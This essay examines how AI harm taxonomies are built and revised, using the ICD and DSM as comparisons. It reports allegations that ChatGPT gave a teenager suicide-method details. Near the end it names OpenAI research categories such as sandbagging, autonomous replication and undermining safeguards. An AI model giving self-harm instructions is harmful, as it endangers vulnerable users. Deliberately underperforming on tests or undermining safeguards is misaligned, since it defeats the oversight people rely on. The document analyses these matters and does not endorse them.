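# How AI harm taxonomies are drawn, contested and revised

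## What an AI harm taxonomy is and why disease classification is a useful comparison

An AI harm taxonomy is an organised list of harm categories, with definitions, for sorting what AI systems produce or cause. AI companies use these lists to decide which prompts and answers to block, benchmark makers to choose test questions, regulators to say which risks a developer must assess, and people who run incident databases to file reports of failures. Typical entries include "self-harm", "hate" and "privacy". A harm with its own entry usually gets a filter or a set of test prompts. People can also count it, whereas harms without an entry tend to go uncounted unless somebody files them under another name.

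Medicine has been classifying diseases for much longer than anyone has been classifying AI harms. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) descends from a list of causes of death that statisticians adopted in 1893, and American psychiatrists have published their Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) since 1952. The people who maintain them have had to decide how to divide diseases into separate categories and what to do with old statistics when the categories change. Makers of AI harm taxonomies now face the same decisions with only a few years of experience.

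### The parts of a category

The shortest taxonomies only name their categories, so a reader can't tell whether "self-harm" includes smoking or a novel about a suicide. Most taxonomies in use therefore add a definition, examples and exclusions. AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers) from the engineering consortium MLCommons, includes all three. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines a violation in the category "suicide and self-harm" as a response that enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm, and gives suicide, self-injury and disordered eating as examples. The exclusions allow a response to describe suicide or give information about it. They even allow a response to encourage smoking or extreme sports, because people don't do these things in order to injure themselves.

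Many taxonomies also have a hierarchy. MLCommons puts self-harm in a group of physical hazards, and keeps separate groups for nonphysical hazards and for "contextual" ones, which matter only in some products. Sexual content, for example, may be a fault in an app for children but a selling point in another product. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's content filter, further divides self-harm into a general category for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, and two narrower ones for speakers who express an intention to harm themselves and for instructions on how to do it.

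Some lists have severity levels, which rank the cases within a category. Hive, which sells moderation software, uses such levels in some of its categories, as its *Text Moderation* explains, and lets one message belong to several categories. OpenAI's filter returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, which expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs there, not how severe it is. A mild remark that is plainly about self-harm can therefore score higher than a desperate one in veiled language.

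### One exchange under four schemes

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. By their account, which Fortune (2025) summarised, he told ChatGPT in the months before his death that he was thinking of suicide and asked about methods, and the chatbot replied with details. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. Four kinds of scheme could classify his exchange with ChatGPT about methods, and people consult each to learn something different.

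Operators use a moderation classifier, a model that labels prompts and outputs by harm category, to detect whether text contains listed kinds of material. Under OpenAI's definitions, Raine's message belongs in the intent category, and the reply, if it was as the complaint describes, belongs in the instructions category. These labels don't depend on whether the reply was a good one. OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises them to treat scores as signals rather than block text automatically.

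The lawsuit gives a rare view of such labels in use. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Although the system flagged these messages, it scored the last image Raine uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm. Company policy sets what should happen after a message is flagged, and the family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before the death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

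A safety benchmark measures how often a system gives unacceptable answers to a standard set of prompts. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of its 12 hazard categories, and a group of AI models judges the responses. The benchmark assesses only the response for violations and treats Raine's own message, which a moderation classifier would label, as context. ChatGPT's answer to him would pass or fail depending on how specific it was. The benchmark's guidance generally allows generic information that is too indirect to act on, of the kind a search engine might supply. It forbids help with self-harm that goes beyond common knowledge, even when the user shows no sign of being vulnerable.

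Each AILuminate test also consists of one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue and the cumulative effect of repeated conversations, and version 1.1 has the same restriction, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* This is a large omission for a case in which the alleged harm built up over months. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI also evaluated its earlier model, GPT-4o, almost entirely with isolated prompts, which it infers from the company's published account of its GPT-5 tests. The benchmark grades a system as a whole. MLCommons awards "Good" to a system that gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system, so a single very harmful response barely affects the grade.

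A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The people who apply it want to know whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after Raine's death, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this bar high on purpose and says that other parts of its safety work address lesser harms. The exchange falls far below that bar, as would a hundred separate deaths of the same kind.

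Such a framework is also used before any harm has occurred. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published in May to show how its practices fit new Californian and European law. The systemic risks in this framework include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and the first uses a threshold of thousands of deaths rather than 50.

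An incident database records what happened, to whom, and which AI system had a part in it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) gives the date of Raine's death, names OpenAI as the alleged developer and lists nine harmed parties, ranging from Raine himself to chatbot users in general. A machine classifier labelled the case "Overreliance and unsafe use", a category under human-computer interaction in a risk taxonomy from MIT. The label does not mention self-harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate, partly automated monitor, and OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) lists the harm types as "physical (death)" and "psychological". Its AI-written explanation treats the case as an incident because the use of the system led "directly or indirectly" to injury, which OpenAI disputes in court.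 The OECD's automatic text sometimes hedges the causal link and sometimes states it as fact, while the AI Incident Database qualifies nearly every clause with "allegedly" or "reportedly".

The two databases also count differently. The AI Incident Database groups eight reports under one incident number. The OECD monitor grouped dozens of articles under its 2025 entry, but it added another entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), when Raine's mother campaigned for new legislation, so anyone who counts its entries counts one death twice. A researcher looking for a 2025 figure on chatbots and self-harm could find a number of flagged messages, a share of failed test prompts, or a count of deaths filed under overreliance, and none of these can be converted into the others.

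### Hazard, risk and harm

Part of the trouble is that the lists contain different sorts of things. A hazard is a possible source of damage, a risk combines the chance of damage with its size, and a harm is the damage itself. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the example of a chemical plant. The chemicals are the same hazard wherever the plant stands, but the risk from an explosion is greater in a densely populated area, and there is no harm until something explodes. The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" when an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led to harm, and an "AI hazard" when it could plausibly lead to harm. Ghosh and colleagues follow this usage in calling AILuminate's categories hazards, and they caution that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

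Other lists do not separate the terms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. Suppose an analyst files the Raine case on a list that contains both "inadequate fail-safes" and "physical injury". The complaint alleges both, so the analyst records two harms for one death. The analyst then files a second chatbot that has equally poor fail-safes but has not yet hurt anyone. The list now shows three harms, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell that one person has died and that the other two entries are product faults.

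Pownall and Kanayama suspect a motive behind some of this, because talk of risk lets companies treat present damage as speculation about the future. That may be so in places, but their op-ed offers little evidence for it, and its own definition of risks, as negative impacts that "will occur", leaves out probability. The terms are hard to define precisely, even for people who are trying to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a more practical remedy. Its framework includes both actual and potential harm but requires analysts to mark which is which. CSET also separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, and warns that data on tangible harm will be more consistent. "Harm taxonomy" has meanwhile become the general name for all these lists, including those that contain only hazards or risks.

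### The ICD and the DSM

The World Health Organization has maintained the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) since 1948, when the sixth revision extended it from causes of death to illnesses and injuries that people survive. A doctor writes a cause of death on a certificate, and a coder or computer program translates it into the ICD code for that condition. Statistics offices can then compare causes of death across countries and decades. The current revision, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022, though countries are adopting it at their own pace.

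Since 1983 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has paid hospitals largely by "diagnosis-related group", a fixed amount for each type of case. It works out the group mainly from ICD codes, so the choice between two neighbouring codes can change a hospital's income.

The American Psychiatric Association, a professional body, maintains the DSM. Its third edition, in 1980, gave disorders explicit criteria, typically a minimum number of symptoms from a list over a minimum period, so that different psychiatrists would reach the same diagnosis for the same patient. Researchers used the criteria to select patients for studies, which tied the evidence about treatments to the manual's categories. American insurers commonly want a diagnosis before they pay for treatment, and the manual provides one with the matching ICD code. Courts also use the manual, although it carries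 a warning about such use. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court drew on the DSM when it struck down Florida's rigid IQ cutoff for deciding whether an intellectual disability exempted a prisoner from execution.

All this makes the DSM awkward to change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes proposals from a committee that the association set up in 2024. The proposals would add social circumstances and biological markers to the assessment, allow diagnoses at different levels of specificity, and rename the book the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. Clinicians might welcome the flexibility, but it may not suit insurers' claims departments, which need one code per claim.

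Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made this sort of conflict a central theme of *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems that discusses the ICD at length. They argue that a widely used classification has to serve several communities with conflicting needs, and that its categories reflect compromises between those needs. A statistician wants a few stable categories, so that this year's deaths remain comparable with those of 1960. A clinician wants detail that bears on treatment. A public health officer wants a new infection to show up at once, even if that makes the figures harder to compare over time. Bowker and Star think any category favours some points of view over others, so better engineering would not remove the conflict. They want the makers of a classification to keep their choices visible, so that the people affected can dispute them.

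AILuminate already has, on a small scale, the problem of serving users with different needs. MLCommons intends it for model developers, companies that build products on their models, standards bodies and policymakers. A developer benefits most from fine categories that can be used to locate a weakness, while a policymaker needs a list simple enough for an entire industry to accept.

### How far the comparison carries

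AI harm taxonomies most resemble disease classifications in having varied users, disputed borders between categories, and a need for long runs of data. A chatbot that coaches a user into dangerous dieting might belong under self-harm or health advice, just as a patient's symptoms may fit two neighbouring disorders. AILuminate avoids this choice by asking annotators only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, which is enough for an overall grade but not for counting cases of each kind. AI data series are still short, but the AI Incident Database already holds events from 2014, and each added year makes redefining a category more disruptive.

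One difference is that AI harm categories are openly normative. Somebody decides what not to tolerate, whereas a pathologist discovers a tumour. OpenAI's filter, for example, treats abuse of people for their caste as hate and abuse of chess players as harassment, while AILuminate permits responses that demean people for their profession or political affiliation. The contrast is weaker for psychiatry, where a diagnosis often depends on whether symptoms cause significant distress or disrupt ordinary life, and where one of the 2026 roadmap papers discusses whether functioning and quality of life belong in every complete diagnosis. So the DSM is probably the better guide to arguments over what should count as a harm, and the ICD to maintaining statistics.

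AI systems also change faster than most diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-10 in 1990 and ICD-11 in 2019, and the fourth and fifth editions of the DSM came out 19 years apart. Most diseases change slowly enough for revisions that far apart. Raine had used GPT-4o. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, before his parents filed their suit and before the AI Incident Database opened its record. The tools used to measure harm change too. OpenAI says it will continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation filter, and that developers who rely on particular scores may need to recalibrate.

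AI also has no equivalent of the World Health Organization. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* once catalogued 26 taxonomies, most from 2023 or earlier. Taxonomies differ in where they place self-harm. An early OpenAI moderation paper made it one of five main categories, an earlier paper on adapting models to social values had put it under abuse, violence and threat, and Meta's Llama 2 paper grouped it with defamation and discrimination. The nearest thing to an official list, the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, covers only severe risks from the most capable models. CSET accepts the variety and invites users to add categories, provided they document them. A hospital coder must use an ICD category even if they think it is badly drawn, whereas an AI company that dislikes a category can write a new list, and in most cases no rule requires it to publish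 a table that translates the old list into the new one.

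## Where the categories in a first draft come from

People who write a new harm taxonomy usually take their first categories from criminal law, existing government and company rules, earlier taxonomies and research, or records of past incidents. Most projects combine these sources but usually rely on one more than the others, and the first draft tends to leave out harms that the main source covers poorly.

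Hiring discrimination is a useful example to follow through the process, because many countries prohibit it and few people would defend it. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and the model places women slightly below equally qualified men. No single ranking looks wrong, and the applicants never see the model. Whether a taxonomy has a category for this harm depends largely on what its makers were reading when they wrote it.

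### Criminal law and shared prohibitions

MLCommons drafted the hazard list for version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark, a trial release, over ten weeks. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that a few of them wrote the list while a larger working group commented at weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and the community guidelines of more than ten trust and safety organisations. They then refined the definitions by writing test prompts and fixing wording that caused problems.

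The group included a harm if it met any of three criteria. The first was that countries widely recognise the activity as illegal, for which the group cited the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice, a template for countries rebuilding their legal systems after a war. The other two were that the harm poses especially high risks to society, as election misinformation does, or to individuals, as the release of private information does. This produced 13 categories, of which version 0.5 tested seven. Version 1.0, released as AILuminate, has 12 and tests them all.

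| Hazard category | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Tested | Physical hazard |
| Sex-related crimes | Tested | Physical hazard |
| Child sexual exploitation | Tested | Physical hazard |
| Suicide and self-harm | Tested | Physical hazard |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Tested | Physical hazard |
| Nonviolent crimes | Tested | Nonphysical hazard |
| Hate | Tested | Nonphysical hazard |
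| Privacy | Listed, not tested | Nonphysical hazard |
| Intellectual property | Listed, not tested | Nonphysical hazard |
| Defamation | Listed, not tested | Nonphysical hazard |
| Sexual content | Listed, not tested | Contextual hazard |
| Specialised advice | Listed, not tested | Contextual hazard |
| Elections | Listed, not tested | Part of specialised advice |

Criminal law is a convenient starting point for an industry standard because developers in different countries can agree that a chatbot should not help with murder or fraud. It also settles some borderline cases. Version 0.5 leaves out offences that usually bring only a municipal fine, such as littering, and acts that lead only to civil claims, such as breach of contract. But much of the list has little to do with crime. Suicide is legal in most countries, as is watching pornography that shows consenting adults, which Vidgen and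 colleagues give as an example of something the international community doesn't treat as a crime. The group included categories like these because it judged the risk especially high, but it set no threshold for that.

The group also compared its seven tested categories with 17 other taxonomies. Four of them covered all seven categories, and another seven lacked only one. Some of this overlap probably reflects borrowing rather than independent agreement, because the group had read more than 25 taxonomies before finishing its own. Nearly all of the other taxonomies had extra categories, such as profanity and misinformation. The group said it would review these for the next version, but version 1.0 includes neither profanity nor misinformation.

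Version 1.0 moved elections into "specialised advice", alongside financial, medical and legal matters. Ghosh and colleagues define the enlarged category but do not explain the move. Version 0.5 had cited election misinformation as a prime example of a risk to society, whereas specialised advice is a category about missing disclaimers. Annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it warns the user that the advice may be unreliable, but their instructions tell them to ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot therefore passes if it gives the wrong polling date with a disclaimer and fails if it gives the right date without one. MLCommons may have wanted a rule that evaluators could apply without knowing every country's election calendar, but that is a guess.

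Some definitions changed too. Version 1.0 lists hacking among nonviolent crimes and cruelty to animals among violent ones, neither of which version 0.5 had named. It also narrowed the hate category by dropping the subcategories for physical harm and "economic exclusion". The category now covers only responses that demean or dehumanise people for their sensitive personal characteristics, and hate-motivated crimes belong with the other crimes.

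The hate category is the closest the MLCommons list comes to covering discrimination in hiring. Vidgen and colleagues took its protected groups from anti-discrimination law and linked to employment guidance from the American and British authorities. A chatbot's answer urging a manager not to hire Muslims might have counted as encouraging economic exclusion under version 0.5, but it violates the hate category in version 1.0 only if it also demeans Muslims. The model that ranks applications falls outside both versions because it produces no hateful text. The legal condition doesn't help much either, because discrimination by an employer is usually a civil matter in the United States, and version 0.5 set aside acts that lead only to civil penalties.

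MLCommons says it left out bias because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions, and the benchmark tests single exchanges. That is a fair reason, since one low ranking for one woman doesn't prove bias, and an evaluator would need hundreds of comparable applications to see the pattern. But the benchmark's purpose also excludes this case. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, explained in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the benchmark deals with "product safety", meaning hazards that come from users or threaten them. A rejected applicant is not a user of the employer's software, and the employer may have no bad intentions.

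In work on bias supported by MLCommons, a group of experts is writing pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and using software to compare the sentiment of the two answers. The pairs cover stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings. The comparison could show that a chatbot writes more warmly about girls who dance ballet than about boys who do, though a difference in tone is quite different from a lower place in a ranking.

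The list is also less international than its legal basis suggests. Vidgen and colleagues wanted to base it on international norms. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team, though global and multilingual, wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English and followed American cultural norms.

### Government regulations and company policies

A taxonomy can include everything that at least one authority forbids, not only what nearly all of them forbid. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes this approach. It lists the 314 risks named in eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI developers on what customers may not do with a model.

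"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" builds its taxonomy from government and company policies. The researchers read every line and grouped passages on the same subject, and they avoided language models in case these made things up. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews it. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine, finance and accounting. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both companies name, and accounting as one that only Google names. They filed all four under "advice in heavily regulized industries". That category and automated decision-making make up "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational risks". The whole taxonomy has four levels, with 4 categories at the top,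 16 at the second level, 45 at the third and 314 at the bottom.

Policies that share a heading can differ widely in what they prohibit. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 kinds, and no company names more than six of them. Most developers have some rule against celebrating suffering, but Cohere forbids belittling victims, Mistral forbids denying the Holocaust, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu forbid whitewashing wars of aggression. Government documents tend to be less specific. AIR 2024 notes that they often omit language models promoting self-harm, which company policies do address.

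However, the total of 314 is less impressive than it sounds, because 132 of the categories, or 42%, come from combining lists. For discrimination, the researchers combined 20 protected characteristics, such as gender, caste and age, with each kind of discriminatory activity to get 60 categories. They combined kinds of privacy violation with kinds of sensitive data to get another 72. The list would have been much shorter if they had treated discrimination and privacy like the other subjects. Some of the paper's other counts are inconsistent. It gives 16 mid-level categories for the American document in one place and 20 in another, and it gives the number of risks shared by all three jurisdictions as seven but then lists ten.

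Chinese rules name several risks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI does not. One is "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. The Chinese rules also require an ethics review for systems that can mobilise public opinion, and they list violations of image rights and damage to a person's dignity, honour and reputation. Only the executive order named harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance and worse jobs. None of the company policies mentioned it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a new edition of the taxonomy limited to rules in force might lose the category even though nothing had improved for workers.

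The main weakness of this method is that an entry in AIR 2024 shows only that some government or company objects to something, and governments object to criticism as well as to harm. The researchers say that Chinese pressure on companies over risks like "subverting state power" amounts to censorship, but they keep the categories because they aim to record what the rules contain. This weakness matters more once somebody uses the list for testing. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) organises a safety benchmark by the same four levels, and a benchmark of this kind could mark a model down for helping a dissident.

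Some rules in the collection are weaker than their place in the taxonomy suggests. The EU's documents mention 23 of the 45 mid-level categories, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. Many of the others appear in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose.

The choice of documents also affected the categories. The researchers left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as too general to add new categories, and frontier safety frameworks because these guide a company's decision to release a model rather than forbid particular uses. The remaining company documents were mostly instructions to customers. A developer writing such instructions thinks about what customers might do wrong, and has little reason to mention damage from its own conduct or from a model that works as intended. Companies also write with their own products in mind. Only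 Stability AI, known for image generators, had a specific rule about non-consensual nudity.

The employer's hiring ranking would fall into one of the 60 discrimination categories, under gender. It could also count as automated decision-making, where the rules of all three jurisdictions mention algorithmic bias. A model that ranks only older women too low, while treating young women and older men fairly, is harder to classify. Each of the 60 categories covers a single characteristic, so an analyst would have to file the case once under gender and once under age, and neither entry would show that the model ranked only older women too low.

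### Earlier taxonomies and research papers

The label "overreliance and unsafe use", applied to Adam Raine's death, comes from a taxonomy built by reviewing other taxonomies. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, using inclusion rules fixed in advance. They asked the people who wrote these documents for further suggestions, and checked the documents' references and later papers that cited them. This gave them 43 documents. They copied the risks from each into a database, with quotations and page numbers.

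The researchers sorted the entries using a method called "best fit framework synthesis". They picked the existing classification that best suited their purpose and tried to file every risk in it. When a risk did not fit, they widened a category, added a new one or rearranged the structure, then went through the risks again until the scheme could hold the whole database. The method saves work, and anyone who doubts a category can look up the quotations behind it. It probably also favours the classification that the researchers start with. Their reason for changing a category is that a risk clearly does not fit, so they have much less reason to change one that is vague enough to hold almost anything.

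The researchers built two taxonomies because they soon found that a single scheme could not fit all their sources. Some sources listed broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others listed specific problems, such as "noisy training data", and neither kind of list fit within the other. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused intentionally, and whether they occur before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, with 24 subdomains.

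The coders followed each source's own account without interpreting it. This keeps their opinions out of the data but preserves the gaps in the sources. For 31% of the risks, the source did not make clear whether the harm was intentional.

The MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to its *December 2025 Update* (2025). It added about 300 more in December 2024, 600 in April 2025 and 200 in December 2025, which took the total past 1,700. This growth does not mean that the number of known AI risks more than doubled in 16 months, because the database counts a risk again each time another document mentions it. If 30 documents mention leaks of personal data, the database has at least 30 entries for them. The total also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The original 43 documents contributed an average of about 18 risks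 each, and the nine added in April 2025 contributed an average of more than 60.

For the same reason, a subdomain's share of entries is a poor guide to its importance. In an earlier version, risks from several AI systems interacting made up 3% of the 1,612 entries, but those roughly 50 entries came from only about three of the 65 documents (5%). Unfair discrimination made up 6% of entries and appeared in 63% of documents. The share of documents is a better measure of how widely researchers recognise a risk, though it shows only what they write about, and they may neglect harms that are common but hard to study.

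Merging many lists corrects for the narrowness of each. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered them all. Only 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems, so someone who started from a handful of well-known taxonomies could easily have missed the subject. But the repository can include a harm only after it appears in a published classification, which means a delay. Evidence from real cases also reaches the repository through these classifications. Two of the nine documents added in December 2025 were built from incidents, one from 499 reported failures of generative AI and the other from 135 cases involving chatbots.

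Disease classification began in a similar way. In 1893, the French statistician Jacques Bertillon drew up a list of causes of death based on one that the city of Paris was already using, which combined English, German and Swiss classifications.

A reviewer can also look for harms in ordinary research papers instead of existing taxonomies. In 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues did this in a scoping review, which surveys what a field has covered. They examined 172 papers and sorted the harms into five groups. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, and allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups, interpersonal harms damage relationships or a person's safety and privacy, and societal harms affect whole communities or institutions.

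The employer's ranking is a standard example of an allocative harm. It most likely belongs under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" in the MIT taxonomy, which covers unequal treatment that leads to unfair outcomes. But the taxonomy also has a subdomain for systems whose accuracy depends on a person's group, often because of biased training data. If the model underrates women because it learned mainly from men's applications, both subdomains apply. There is plenty of literature on this harm, but it is spread across several categories, so a researcher who wanted to collect everything in the repository about hiring would have to search both subdomains and might also look under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality".

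### Recorded incidents and volunteers

People who maintain an incident collection have a different task, because they must classify cases that have already happened. AIAAIC, an independent public repository, held more than 1,500 incidents and issues when its managers found that their old categories were no longer adequate, partly because of new problems with generative AI. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 25 volunteers wrote a replacement. They had answered an open call in June 2023 and came from several countries and professions, including journalism and law.

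The volunteers began by asking about 50 people connected with the repository, mostly its users, what they needed from it. They then reviewed existing taxonomies and wrote a first version, drawing their definitions partly on human rights charters such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. After showing the draft to outside experts, they tested it on 39 real incidents between February and April 2024, making more than 1,000 annotations. They compared their answers and rewrote definitions that had led people to different conclusions.

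The resulting taxonomy groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These types describe damage to people or their surroundings, regardless of its cause, so an analyst can use the same category for harms caused by a chatbot, a facial recognition camera or a simple scoring formula.

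Because they worked from incidents, the volunteers could also include harms that a benchmark cannot test. Ghosh and colleagues reasonably describe environmental impact as "untestable", since no prompt to a chatbot will reveal how much water a data centre uses. But a newspaper can report that a town's water supply is under strain, and a taxonomy built from incidents then needs a category for it. Even so, environmental harm is missing from more than half of the eight taxonomies that Abercrombie and colleagues compared with their own.

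Discrimination in hiring clearly belongs under human rights and civil liberties in this scheme. This is partly due to the charters, because equal treatment is a basic principle of human rights law, whereas the criminal codes that MLCommons consulted mainly cover violence, theft and similar crimes. An incident can involve several harms, so an annotator could also record lost income as financial harm and distress as psychological harm. The annotator labels each harm as actual or potential, and it counts as actual only if published reports explicitly state that it occurred. If a journalist showed that the employer's model ranked women lower but found no one who had lost a job because of it, the lost income would be a potential harm.

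More seriously, this incident may never reach the repository. AIAAIC relies on news stories, court records and research, and Abercrombie and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures. The resemblance to disease classification is weak here, because in countries with good death registration a statistics office receives a certificate for nearly every death, including unremarkable ones. Nobody files a comparable record when a model ranks an applicant too low, and the applicant usually gets a rejection that gives no reason.

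An incident collection also provides little information about disasters that have not happened yet, and the volunteers deliberately limited themselves to documented and near-term harms. Their list is therefore little help to someone worried about an AI-designed pathogen. MLCommons has a category for that threat, based on risk alone.

The open call brought in people whom a company or a standards body might not have consulted, and nobody paid them to reach a particular result. But people who volunteer for fortnightly meetings about classification are not very typical of the people AI systems harm. Other researchers have looked for public input in social media posts, where people complain about AI without having to join a project. When the paper appeared, nobody outside the group had tested the categories. The volunteers had already spent hundreds of hours on the work, and Abercrombie and colleagues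 doubt that this is sustainable, although they expect to keep adding categories as new incidents come in.

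## The criteria that decide whether a harm gets its own category

The first draft of a taxonomy usually lists more harms than anyone can test or monitor, so some makers set inclusion criteria, the conditions a harm must meet to get its own category. MLCommons admitted a harm to version 0.5 of its benchmark if it met any one of three conditions, and ended up with 13 categories. OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five conditions in its Preparedness Framework, and tracks three categories.

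OpenAI adopted those conditions in April 2025 and, in the same document, dropped persuasion, a risk it had tracked since 2023. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same risk. Both companies build general-purpose chatbots and reserve their frameworks for severe harm, so the disagreement probably stems more from how they choose categories than from what their models can do.

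### OpenAI's five criteria

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI had no formal test for choosing them. It described the list as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and admitted that the list was almost certainly incomplete. It therefore promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of risk nobody had yet identified.

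The beta set four risk levels for persuasion. A low-risk model could write content about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-risk one could match a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-risk model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-risk one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would not release a model that stayed above medium in any category after safeguards, so a high persuasion score alone would have blocked a release.

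In the second version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a credible scenario reaches the framework's bar for severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars).
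- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

As worded, OpenAI's "plausible" and "severe" criteria overlap almost completely, since both require a believable route to severe harm. OpenAI says it drew its criteria partly from Meta's frontier framework.

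Three capabilities met the criteria and became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these at each deployment the framework covers, and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. It also created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. For each Research Category, OpenAI works on threat models, which are accounts of how the harm would come about, and on ways to measure it.

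Nuclear risk is a fairly clear example of how a criterion affects a harm's category. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people at once, but much of the expertise needed to build one is secret, and OpenAI says it can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It therefore moved nuclear risk from the tracked list to the research list, where work on it continues, whereas persuasion went to neither list.

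### The removal of persuasion

In a one-paragraph explanation, OpenAI says that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which criterion they fail. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the category with the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also supports laws and technical standards for labelling where content came from. Such labels may help expose a faked video, but they would do little about a chatbot that persuades someone in conversation.

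The beta's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). Deception now appears under undermining safeguards, and social engineering under long-range autonomy. Persuasion of the general public was the main part to lose its place.

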